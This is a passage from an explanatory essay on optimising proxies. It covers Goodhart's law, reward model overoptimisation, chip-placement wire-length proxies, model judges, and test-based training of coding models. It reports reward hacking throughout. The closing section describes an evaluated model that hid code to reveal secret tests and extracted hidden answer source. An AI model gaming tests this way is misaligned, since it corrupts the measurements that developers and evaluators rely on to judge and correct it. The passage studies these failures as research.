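A high enough floor on *b* leaves the user better off than at the start. If *b* cannot fall below −0.5, the run ends at *a* = 0.33 with a utility of −0.17. Theorem 1 still holds, because *b* ends exactly at its floor. The break-even floor in this example is −1, and with any lower floor the user would have done better without the optimiser.

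That threshold depends on the starting point. If the user had started at the best state, with *a* and *b* both at zero, any floor below zero would leave the user worse off. If *a* had been more neglected at the start, with *a* = −3 and *b* = 0.67, even a floor of −2 would leave the user better off. An incomplete objective is therefore less dangerous when it targets something users have badly neglected than when it targets something already close to the right level.

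Physical limits can cap the harm an optimiser does to an unmeasured attribute. A chair cannot have less than no padding, so removing padding can do no more harm than a bare seat would. But some attributes become intolerable long before they reach a physical limit, so the limit gives little protection. For example, a backrest's flexibility grows without limit as its material shrinks towards zero, so the backrest becomes too flexible to use before the material is gone.

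The paper's main illustration shows how much floors matter. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell imagine a website that recommends content and has four goals: ad revenue, engagement quality, variety of content and community well-being. The true utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to no more than 100, which represents limited attention and screen space. Ad revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and variety are harder and more costly to measure, and well-being is extremely difficult to measure. The proxy includes only ad revenue and engagement quality.

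Suppose the first two start at 1 and the last two at 7, so the squares add to 100 and the utility is 16. (The paper's description of the example gives no starting numbers.) If the optimiser raises the first two equally, the utility rises to 20 when all four reach 5. The proxy is highest when the first two reach about 7.07 and the last two fall to zero. This leaves the user with a utility of about 14.1, only about 2 lower than at the start.

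This example does not quite meet the conditions of Theorem 2, although Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present it as one that does. The model requires the constraint to rise with every attribute, but the square of a number rises with the number only when the number is positive. The square of −3 uses as much of the limit as the square of 3, so an optimiser would gain nothing by pushing well-being below zero. If the attributes cannot be negative, the constraint does rise with each of them, but then the utility can never be negative either. The example shows over-optimisation well, but the unlimited loss in Theorem 2 needs a different constraint, such as the exponential one above.

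The theorem also fails if the attributes do not compete for a shared resource. If *a* and *b* have separate limits of 0.69 each, *a* can rise from −1 to 0.69 while *b* stays at 0.49. The utility ends at 1.18, and the optimiser gains nothing by changing *b*. The chair's colour in the earlier example also does not compete for a shared resource. Similarly, if some of the material is unused at the start, the optimiser can raise *a* without lowering *b* until the spare material runs out.

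Sometimes improving one attribute also improves another, as when a lighter chair becomes easier to carry. If *b* always equalled *a* in the invented example, rewarding *a* would raise both until they reached zero, which is the best state for the user. The model excludes this case because it lets the optimiser lower any attribute without lowering the others. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the case corresponds roughly to a negative *C*₁₂, where a bonus for one task encourages the other. A user who knows that two attributes are linked this way may safely leave one out, as long as the link still holds for the unusual designs an optimiser finds.

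Theorem 2 assumes that the search runs to the end with a fixed objective, and the paper's remedies relax that assumption or protect the omitted attributes. The theorem does not specify how long the damage takes. In the two-attribute example, stopping the search at *a* = 0 would give the user the best possible result, and stopping anywhere before *a* = 0.49 would still leave a gain. But *a* rises smoothly through both points, so the user has to know something about *b* to choose when to stop. Waiting until the score has almost stopped improving would be too late, because the utility has already fallen to −2.33 when *a* has covered 96% of the distance from zero to its maximum.

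## Replacing a quality with a score

Designers can measure a missing quality and add the score to the objective. But measures of qualities such as comfort usually contain errors, and an optimiser that picks the highest score tends to pick a candidate whose score overstates the quality. This may only waste part of the search, or it may leave the user worse off than a random choice would. The outcome depends mainly on how common very large errors are and whether they occur in bad candidates.

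### Why the best score disappoints

Suppose that

score = quality + error

and that quality and error are independent and follow normal distributions (bell curves) with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The score then has a variance of 2, so its standard deviation is about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, which makes the best score about 4.6. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of scores, so on average half of the winning score is quality, or about 2.3.

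Anyone who took the score literally would get half the quality they expected, but a candidate with a quality of 2.3 is still better than about 99% of the others. A perfect measure would have found one with a quality of 3.24, so the error lowers the quality of the chosen candidate by a little under 1.

The general formula appears in a paper on AI training, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. If quality and error are independent and normal, and both have a mean of 0, then

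expected quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

If the error variance is 4 instead of 1, the highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates has an expected score of 7.2 but an expected quality of only 1.4. The noisier measure therefore leads to a winner with a higher score and lower quality. Searching more candidates still helps, since with the original error variance of 1, the highest-scoring of a million would have an expected quality of about 3.4.

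### Rare large errors

A hypothetical measure might be exactly right for 199 candidates in 200 and add a huge amount to the score of the other one. Any candidate with such an error would outscore every candidate without one. If the errors also varied enough in size, the candidate with the largest error would get the highest score regardless of its quality.

The table gives the expected quality of the winner. In the third column, the errors are unrelated to quality. In the fourth, they occur only in bad candidates, whose quality is −2.

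| Candidates searched | Normal errors | Rare errors, unrelated to quality | Rare errors, in bad candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.46 | 1.37 |
| 50 | 1.59 | 1.75 | 1.31 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.52 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.02 | −1.97 |

With 10 candidates, both versions of the rare-error measure do better than the measure with normal errors, because they are usually exact. But among 1,000 candidates, at least one almost certainly has a huge error, and the search finds it. A team that compared the measures in a small trial would therefore choose the wrong one for a large search.

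This is an example of *Goodhart's law*, which says that a measure tends to become less reliable once people target it. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, define several forms of it. They write the measure as *M* = *G* + ξ, where *G* is the goal and ξ is the error, and represent optimisation by keeping only the cases in which *M* exceeds a threshold *m*. They then raise *m* and track the average of *G* among the remaining cases and the correlation between *G* and *M*.

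| Form | What happens as the threshold rises |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart | The correlation stays positive and the average goal approaches its highest possible value |
| Benign | The correlation tends to zero, but the average goal still approaches its highest possible value |
| Weak | The average goal stays below some level short of its highest possible value |
| Strong | The average goal falls to its lowest possible value |

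The example with normal errors is benign because candidates that score above 10 still have an average quality of more than 5. However, the score hardly helps to rank these candidates. Its correlation with quality is only about 0.13 among them, compared with 0.71 before any selection.

Majka and El-Mhamdi show that this case remains benign when goal and error are related, provided the goal varies more than the error. If *a* is the variance of the goal, *b* the variance of the error and *c* their covariance, then for a high threshold

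average goal ≈ *m*(*a* + *c*)/(*a* + *b* + 2*c*)

The proviso guarantees that *a* + *c* is positive. Without it, the average goal can fall as the score rises. For example, with *a* = 1, *b* = 4 and *c* = −1.5, the average goal is −*m*/4. But *a* + *c* is also the covariance between goal and proxy, so when it is negative the two would already move in opposite directions among ordinary candidates, and a simple check would reveal the problem. Rare large errors are harder to find because an ordinary sample may contain none.

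The milder results depend on *light tails*, meaning that extreme values are very rare, as in a normal distribution. With a *heavy tail*, they are much more common. Earlier work, which Majka and El-Mhamdi summarise, assumed that goal and error were independent. If the goal has a heavy tail and the error a light one, there is no Goodhart effect, because the best candidates are so much better than the rest that the error barely matters. If the error has the heavy tail and the goal the light one, the result is weak, as with the rare errors in the third column of the example.

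The fourth column is also weak by this definition, because quality settles near −2 instead of falling without limit. The weak form therefore includes both slightly disappointing results and results much worse than a random choice.

In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example of the strong form, the goal has a light tail and an average of 1. The error has a heavy tail, and large errors tend to occur where the goal is low. In one version, the average goal among cases above a threshold *m* is about 1/*m*², so at a threshold of 20 it is 0.0025. If the error's tail is slightly lighter, the average falls further, to about 1/*m*³, because large errors are less common but occur with even lower values of the goal.

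Researchers disagree about how often real measures behave like this. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that the strong form is plausibly the default when developers optimise general-purpose AI hard. They reason that some gap between what developers intend and what they train is inevitable, and that this gap is unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for a milder outcome. They also argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and conclude that developers need to limit optimisation. Their argument does not draw on a survey of real errors. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for studies of how common heavy tails are in practice. If most errors have light tails, the strong form is a much less plausible default.

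### Measures that work until someone optimises them

People usually choose a proxy because it correlates with what they want in the situations they know. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, base their definition of reward hacking on this. They start from a *base policy*, an existing way of behaving such as ordinary human driving. A measure counts as a proxy if it correlates positively (*r* > 0) with the true reward in the situations that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns a lower true reward than the base policy.

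This definition is narrower than the definition of reward hacking used so far, because it excludes systems that exploit a flaw but still improve on the base policy. It also excludes measures that were never sensible proxies, such as the exact opposite of the true reward, even though optimising that measure would lower the true reward.

One test used a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars travel among many human drivers. The true aim was to reduce total commuting time, and the proxy was average speed. With human driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. When the program optimised average speed, the self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps to the motorway. The cars already on the motorway then moved freely, which raised the average, while those on the ramps waited indefinitely.

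Laidlaw and colleagues found the same pattern in four other environments. In one, a robot meant to water tomatoes also earned proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, because all the tomatoes appeared to be watered from there. In another, a program gave insulin to simulated diabetes patients, and its proxy reward prioritised keeping the cost of insulin low. The table shows the median true reward over five training runs (higher is better).

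| Environment | Base policy | Optimised for the proxy | Optimised for the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | not trained |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 8.54 |

In every case, the system would have done better by keeping the base policy. (Laidlaw and colleagues chose environments that earlier researchers had used to study reward hacking, so the table does not show how often proxies fail in general.)

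They also proved how much improvement a correlation can guarantee. If both gains are in standard deviations of the rewards under the base policy,

true gain ≥ (1/*r*) × (proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²)χ²))

Here χ² measures how far the new policy's behaviour has moved from the base policy's. It is the average ratio of how often the new policy takes an action to how often the base policy took it, minus 1. If the new policy always takes an action that the base policy took 1% of the time, χ² is 100 − 1 = 99. Even with a correlation of 0.9, the proxy then has to rise by more than 4.3 standard deviations before the formula guarantees any true gain.

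The theorem guarantees nothing about behaviour that the base policy never shows. Human drivers almost never stop indefinitely on an on-ramp, so data from ordinary traffic could not show that average speed is a bad measure of that behaviour. A high correlation in existing data is therefore good evidence about small changes in behaviour but poor evidence about large ones.

### A smaller model scored by a larger one

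AI developers face this problem when they train a language model to give answers people like. Having people judge every answer during training would be too slow and expensive, so developers ask them to compare a limited number of pairs of answers and train a *reward model* on the results. The reward model predicts which of two answers a person would prefer and gives each answer a score. Developers then optimise the language model for that score.

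Measuring the damage from over-optimisation would normally require many new human judgements. In 2022, Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a large "gold" reward model, which had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used these labels to train smaller proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They could then optimise an answering model for a proxy's score and check every result against the gold score.

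They optimised in two ways. In *best-of-n* sampling, the model writes *n* answers and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, the program repeatedly adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. To express how far each method had moved the model from its starting point, they used the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. For best-of-*n* it is

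KL = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

which is about 5.9 for *n* = 1,000. With *d* = √KL, these formulas fitted the gold score:

best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*)

The score *R* starts at 0. The α term describes the early gain, and the β term describes the damage that eventually outweighs it. In the best-of-*n* formula, the gold score peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to 0 at twice that distance. For example, if α were 1 and β were 0.2, the peak would come at *d* = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers per question. Returning to 0 would take about 200 billion. With these invented values, best-of-*n* could easily pass the peak but would never in practice lose the whole gain.

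Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using results up to *n* = 1,000, then tested it up to *n* = 60,000, where it held. That is better evidence for the formula than fitting a curve to all the data afterwards. The coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy model, and larger proxies led to less over-optimisation. Training the proxies on more comparisons also reduced it, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons they predicted the gold model's preferences little better than chance.

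Making the answering model larger had less effect than expected. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but the gold score peaked at almost the same distance for both.

The fall in the gold score cannot come only from independent normal errors, because with those alone, quality would keep rising with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues think the main cause was that optimisation produced answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy might keep rewarding extra length well after it stopped improving the answers. The researchers had seen models produce very long answers in other experiments, even when shorter ones would have been better.

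### Later results on reward models

More recent work confirms that a reward model supports only a limited amount of optimisation. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion to find out how the best achievable gold score depends on *M*, the number of comparisons used to train the proxy.

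In a simplified mathematical model, they proved that the gain in quality cannot exceed

σ√(2 min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)})

where σ is the standard deviation of quality among possible answers, *K* is the permitted KL divergence and *p* is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given question. The comparisons contain only so much information about which answers are good. Once *K* passes the logarithm, moving further from the starting model cannot raise this limit, and it risks over-optimisation.

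They then trained proxies on different numbers of comparisons (*M*), from 600 to 300,000, and found the value of *n* up to 8,192 that gave each proxy its highest gold score. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √log *M* explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0% for one based on log *M* and 57.1% for a straight line in *M*. The first two are too close to establish which formula is right for that proxy, but both show rapidly diminishing returns. If the √log *M* curve is right, matching the gain from a 500-fold increase in comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, would take a further 4,000-fold increase, to about 1.2 billion.

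The pattern held when the researchers made the gold model's labels unreliable, so that about a third differed from the exact ones. It also held for a second optimisation method. But both methods only reweighted or selected answers that a fixed model had already written, and Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences and full training to future work. Their formula describes the height of the peak but doesn't cover how steeply quality falls afterwards.

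Laidlaw and colleagues also used a large reward model as the truth and a small one as the proxy in their chatbot test, and the large model's score fell below its starting point. They did not train a chatbot on the large model's score for comparison, because they had found that enough optimisation could exploit that model too. A gold model is therefore a convenient but flawed stand-in for human judgement in an experiment.

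These experiments probably miss some of the damage that occurs when real people supply the labels. Gao and colleagues point out that they measured only the gap between the proxy and the gold labels, and that human labels can also differ from what people want. They also expected their formulas to fail for AI systems that can deliberately manipulate the reward model, which theirs could not.

### Shorter wires and faster chips

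Chip design uses a similar proxy, but engineers can check the result against a detailed calculation of the finished design. A chip contains a few large blocks called *macros*, such as memories, and up to millions of small standard cells. *Placement* software decides where they all go. Engineers can reliably calculate the final speed and power only after later steps distribute the clock signal and route the wires. This takes several hours for each design, so placement software usually minimises an estimate of wire length instead.

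The usual estimate is the *half-perimeter wire length*. For each group of points that a wire must connect, the program draws the smallest rectangle around them and adds its width to its height. If three points lie at (0, 0), (3, 1) and (2, 4), the rectangle is 3 wide and 4 high, so the estimate is 7. The program then adds up the estimates for all the groups on the chip.

*See it to Place it* (2026) calls wire length the standard objective for placement and links it to delay and power, which are good physical reasons to want short wires. It also argues that final results depend on many later choices, so they are not a clean test of placement alone.

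A chip's speed depends on its slowest signals, not on average wire length. *Slack* is how long before its deadline a signal arrives, and it is negative when the signal is late. The *worst negative slack* measures how late the latest signal is, and the *total negative slack* adds up the lateness of all the late signals. A program can shorten a thousand unimportant wires by lengthening one critical wire, and total wire length will still fall.

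Wang, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking End-To-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms*, tested how much this matters. Their benchmark, ChiPBench, contains 20 circuits. They ran six AI-based placement methods and completed the rest of the design process with OpenROAD, an open-source set of tools that also has its own placement method. The results for one processor, ariane133, show the conflict clearly:

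| Placement method | Routed wire length (millions) | Power | Worst negative slack | Total negative slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDMP | 5.69 | 0.350 | −0.982 | −1,914 |
| OpenROAD | 6.83 | 0.359 | −0.498 | −597 |
| MaskPlace | 7.85 | 0.373 | −0.349 | −245 |

AutoDMP's layouts had the shortest wires and used the least power, but their latest signal was almost twice as late as with OpenROAD. MaskPlace had the longest wires of all the methods tested and the best timing. Wang and colleagues attribute AutoDMP's result partly to a later repair step, which added fewer buffers (small circuits that strengthen a signal). This saved power and area but left more signals late.

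Across the benchmark, the half-perimeter estimate predicted final wire length very well, unlike an even simpler estimate that counts only the macros. But final wire length correlated only weakly with timing, so a more accurate estimate of wire length would not solve the timing problem.

Chen and Han (2026), in *PPAPlace*, looked for a point in the process at which an estimate that needs less computation becomes reliable. They made 20 placements of each of ten circuits and used rank correlation to compare how early estimates and final results ordered the placements. A correlation of 1 means the two orders are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated.

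| Estimate | Average rank correlation with final worst slack | Hours per placement |
|---|---|---|
| Half-perimeter wire length | −0.03 | less than 0.01 |
| Timing before the clock network is added | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Timing after the clock network is added | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Timing after a rough plan of the wire routes | 0.86 | 0.20 |
| Full calculation | 1 | 3.7 |

All the placements came from one program run with different settings, so they may have been fairly similar. The result shows that the fastest of them could not be identified by wire length, but doubling the wire length might still slow the chip.

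Chen and Han then trained a neural network to predict timing from a placement, using estimates made after rough routing. On five circuits kept out of training, optimising with these predictions improved the worst slack by 22% and the total slack by 51% on average, compared with OpenROAD's standard method. With their final design, the network's ranking scored only 0.31 for agreement with the reference timing, on another scale from −1 to 1, but its predictions were still more useful than an exact measure of the wrong quality.

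Other recent studies disagree about how poorly wire length works as a score. In *EGGPlacer* (2026), the wire-length estimate based on macros alone had a correlation of −0.474 with routed wire length across four versions of the same method, so lower estimates tended to go with longer routed wires. *PlaceReasoner-Beta* (2026) reports shorter routed wires from a method that focused on data flow and ease of routing and never optimised wire length. In *Mixed-Size Placement Initialization via Stiefel-Manifold Sequential Subspace Optimization* (2026), reductions in estimated wire length carried over to the routed design, but timing did not always improve.

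The most favourable evidence comes from *MacroAgent* (2026). Its method tidies the positions of macros, and it produced shorter routed wires than the other methods on all five test circuits. Compared with an established method, its worst slack was better on four circuits and its total slack was equal or better on all five, with similar power. The tidier layouts also left less dead space between macros, so the better timing may not come from shorter wires alone. These results fit the others if shorter wires improve timing when the program removes needless detours, but stop doing so when it has to choose between shortening critical wires and shortening unimportant ones.

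AlphaChip, a reinforcement learning method that Google researchers published in *Nature* in 2021, optimises a proxy cost made up of wire length, density and congestion. The researchers claimed that its layouts matched or beat those of human experts in power, performance and area, but critics at a 2023 conference questioned this. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, replied that the critics had not pre-trained the system on other chips, had used much less computing power and had stopped training too early. They also say that Alphabet has used the method in its latest chips.

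The critics repeated their tests in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023), which they have since revised to answer these objections. They started from Google's pre-trained model, doubled the suggested number of training rounds and added more modern test circuits. They report that human experts and simulated annealing, a much older search method, still did better than Google's method while using far fewer resources. They also say that, as of November 2025, neither the data nor the code behind the original claims was fully available.

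That dispute is mainly about how well AlphaChip searches and whether others can reproduce its results. Simulated annealing minimised the same proxy cost, so showing that either method does better on it would not show that the proxy cost reliably predicts the quality of the final chip. Testing that requires a full calculation of timing and power for both methods' layouts, which Cheng and colleagues did with commercial software.

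### Rubrics and model judges

Many qualities of a written answer can't be calculated the way timing can. A developer can describe them in a *rubric*, a list of criteria with a number of points for each. Another language model, the *judge*, checks each answer against the criteria, and the training program uses the total points for the criteria met as the reward. The developer can therefore include a requirement such as "explains the cause in plain words" and apply it to far more answers than people could read.

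Suppose a customer writes that a new chair wobbles, and a rubric gives the reply 3 points for identifying the likely cause, 2 for clear instructions and 1 for courtesy. A polite reply with the right cause but muddled instructions earns 4 points. A polite reply with clear instructions but the wrong cause should earn 3, but it earns 6 if the judge finds the diagnosis convincing. Identifying the cause is a good criterion, but the judge cannot inspect the chair, so in practice the rubric rewards a plausible diagnosis, which is easier to produce than a correct one.

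Human judges can make the same mistake. Gao and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned to appear to grasp a ball instead of actually grasping it.

When a judge marks an answer against separate criteria instead of giving it one overall score, a developer can see which criteria the answer failed, correct badly worded ones and add missing ones. But a yes-or-no criterion works like a constraint in structural design, because further improvement does not raise the score once the criterion is met. If one short apology satisfies the criterion for courtesy, the rest of the answer can be curt without lowering the score.

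Reinforcement learning can also turn a rare judging error into a common one. Suppose 2% of a model's answers fool the judge, and each round of training doubles the odds of such an answer compared with the others. After six rounds, these answers make up about 57% of the total. A check of 20 answers before training would have had a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) of finding none of them.

The experiments with reward models used a single learned score, so they do not show how soon this would happen with a rubric. But Laidlaw and colleagues use a definition of a proxy that covers both written and learned measures, and most of the proxies they tested were written by hand. A rubric that agrees well with people on ordinary answers could therefore still fail on the unusual answers that training produces.

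Using several judges helps only with errors they do not share, so it would not help if they all mistook a confident tone for a correct diagnosis. Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest combining several proxies for the same goal, partly because averaging reduces random variation. In the example at the start of this section, averaging four measures with independent errors would raise the expected quality of the best of 1,000 candidates from 2.3 to 2.9. If all four made the same errors, it would stay at 2.3.

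## Language models judged by what can be checked automatically

Developers who train language models to write software can run every attempt and check its results. These checks are fast, need no human judge, and are unaffected by a confident tone, which can lead a language model to overrate a written answer. But they cover only the behaviour that somebody wrote a test for.

### Training on test results

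A *unit test* runs a piece of code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. For a function that returns the larger of two numbers, a test might enter 3 and 8 and check that the result is 8. *Agent-RLVR* (2025) explains that *reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards* (RLVR) replaces the reward model with tests or another automatic grader. The language model attempts a task several times, and a program sets the reward for each attempt by testing it.

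The reward is often all or nothing. For software tasks, *VerlTool* (2025) uses

*R* = 1 if the attempt finishes normally and passes all the tests, and *R* = 0 otherwise.

*CodeContests+* (2025) instead gives a reward of 1 for passing and −1 for failing. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) describes how some widely used training methods then adjust each reward for how well the other attempts at the same task did. They typically subtract the average of the group's rewards and divide by their standard deviation. If rewards are 1 and 0 and two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passing attempt gets (1 − 0.25)/0.43 ≈ 1.7 and each failing one gets about −0.6.

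Both passing attempts get 1.7, even if one is clear and the other is so tangled that nobody could safely change it. If all eight pass, every attempt gets 0, and the task does not train the model to write better code. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in bug fixing, where attempts of very different quality can earn equal rewards.

Passing tests doesn't show whether other programmers can read the code, whether the documentation explains it, whether it will be easy to maintain, or whether it fits the rest of the project. Training on tests doesn't necessarily make all of these qualities worse. Clear code may help a model avoid mistakes, in which case the reward indirectly favours clarity. Documentation usually doesn't affect test results, so the model may keep the habits it learned earlier. But if developers limit the length of each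 attempt, writing documentation leaves less room for the code.

Sometimes developers measure these qualities and still leave them out of the score. In one set of tasks in *SWE Atlas* (2026), a model must write tests for existing code. A judge model checks whether the new tests cover the gaps, are in the right place and follow the project's conventions, but only coverage counts towards the final score.

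### Tests compared with human review

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared test results with a reading of the code. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a set of 18 tasks from two large open-source projects (15 from stdlib-js and 3 from hypothesis). Each task had taken the projects' developers between 20 minutes and four hours, with an average of 1.3 hours. METR scored the model with tests those developers had written, which the model never saw. The model passed 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points.

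METR's researchers then read 15 of the attempts and judged that none could be *merged* (added to the project's code) without substantial extra work. The table shows how common each problem was among the 11 attempts that failed the tests and the 4 that passed.

| Problem | Failed the tests | Passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
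| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

Apart from problems with the main function, the problems were about as common in passing attempts as in failing ones. Only four attempts passed, so the evidence is weak, but it suggests that test results are a poor guide to the quality of documentation or formatting.

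One attempt that METR published, a function for slicing text that may contain emoji, adds 1 to the length of a list and then checks whether the result is 0. The result can never be 0, so the check doesn't affect the output, and no test of the output could reveal the flaw. But the next programmer to read the code has to work out why the check is there.

The passing attempts still had some value. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make one ready to merge, about a third of the time the original work took. METR calls these estimates very rough, and they did not come from the original developers. Both projects also have unusually strict standards, and METR used simple, lightly tuned agent software.

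A larger study by METR (2026) used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems that users or developers had reported in 12 Python projects. Each problem comes with tests that should pass only after a correct fix, and others that check that the rest of the software still works. Four maintainers from these projects, the people who look after the code, reviewed 296 AI-written *pull requests*, or proposed changes, for 95 of the problems. The pull requests came from five models released in 2024 and 2025: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

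METR did not tell the maintainers who had written each change. To check their consistency, it mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier. The maintainers would have merged only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% merge rate scored 50%.

Even after this correction, the maintainers' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower than the test scores. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. METR also estimated the *time horizon* of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. It was about 50 minutes based on the tests and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgements. METR is more confident in the direction of this difference than in its exact size.

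Only some of the rejections were about qualities that are hard to test. The maintainers rejected many changes for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, but others broke unrelated code or did not fix the reported problem. More thorough tests could have caught many of those errors. The reasons for rejection also varied between models. Most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models.

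If training on tests were crowding out code quality, the gap between test scores and maintainers' scores might widen as models improve. METR found that the maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that were the best available at their release, the difference was 4.1, with a standard error of 12.1. The gap could therefore be growing, stable or shrinking.

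The models were at a disadvantage because each had a single attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after comments. However, METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the quality problems, and models released since then may do better.

Neither study shows that training on tests caused the neglect. A model might write poor documentation because nobody rewarded good documentation, or because it lacked information about the project's standards. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to train the same model with and without a reward for documentation.

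### Tests that give the wrong verdict

Tests can also reject good work. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, which its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them:

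- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details of implementation that a correct solution did not need.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for functions that the description never mentioned.
- The other 5.1% had various other flaws.

In one problem, the model has to make a diagram tool take account of Python's type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data it expects. The tests try to import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description does not mention. A model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before the tests check what its code does. The tests for another problem cover three bugs, only one of which is in the description.

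The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI selected from those a strong model kept failing. That is still 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If nobody could solve those 82 without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be 83.6%, only 2.7 points above the best published score at the time, 80.9%.

METR's maintainers had seen tests reject valid solutions much less often. They looked at rejected solutions to 27 problems and found a valid solution to only one of them. This does not contradict the audit, because METR's sample was small and not random, and a test that would reject some valid solutions may still have correctly rejected the ones METR had.

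Some models could draw on information about the benchmark that the problem descriptions did not give. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. In one of these, the tests required a parameter that the description did not ask for, and GPT-5.2 recalled it from the software's release notes in its written reasoning. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some problems. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, which Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels "Flawed".

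OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are also broken, and withdraws the recommendation. Some of the broken tasks had tests that were too strict, and others had tests that were too lax. In 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the engineers judged the main fault to be tests that let incomplete fixes pass.

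*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) traces the problem of lax tests to repair programs that predate today's coding models. *SecProbe* (2026) reports a recent example from security, in which experts judged 8 of 100 patches incomplete even though all 100 had passed tests based on known attacks. The true number may be higher, because the experts reviewed only patches on which two ratings differed widely.

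Errors like these do more damage in training than in an evaluation, because training makes whatever earned the reward more common. *SWE-RM* (2025) points out that automated pipelines produce most of the training tasks for software, and that nobody has checked the quality of many of the tests. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audited SWE-Gym, a collection of such tasks, and identified 484 incorrect patches that had passed. New tests caught 264 of them. The audit could not add tests to 81 tasks, usually because the reference solution was the only correct patch that had passed, so there was no other correct patch to check that a new test was fair.

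### Cheating is a different problem

A model can pass every test honestly and still leave out the documentation, but reward hacking makes the pass itself misleading. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR counted as cheating any attempt that exploited bugs in the evaluation or used methods the task did not allow. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

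METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The estimate varies about 24-fold depending on this choice, and METR does not regard any of the three as robust. Leaving out the cheating removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. From other benchmarks and the general trend, METR concluded that the model was probably not far ahead of its rivals. (OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post. METR says that the review did not change its conclusions.)

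Cheating on tests and neglecting requirements that the tests don't measure need different fixes. Hiding the tests more securely would stop a model from reading them but would not make honest solutions easier to maintain, and requiring documentation for every function would not stop a model from stealing the answers. Even if METR knew exactly which attempts involved cheating, it would have an estimate of how often the model passes but no information about whether anyone would want to work with its code.

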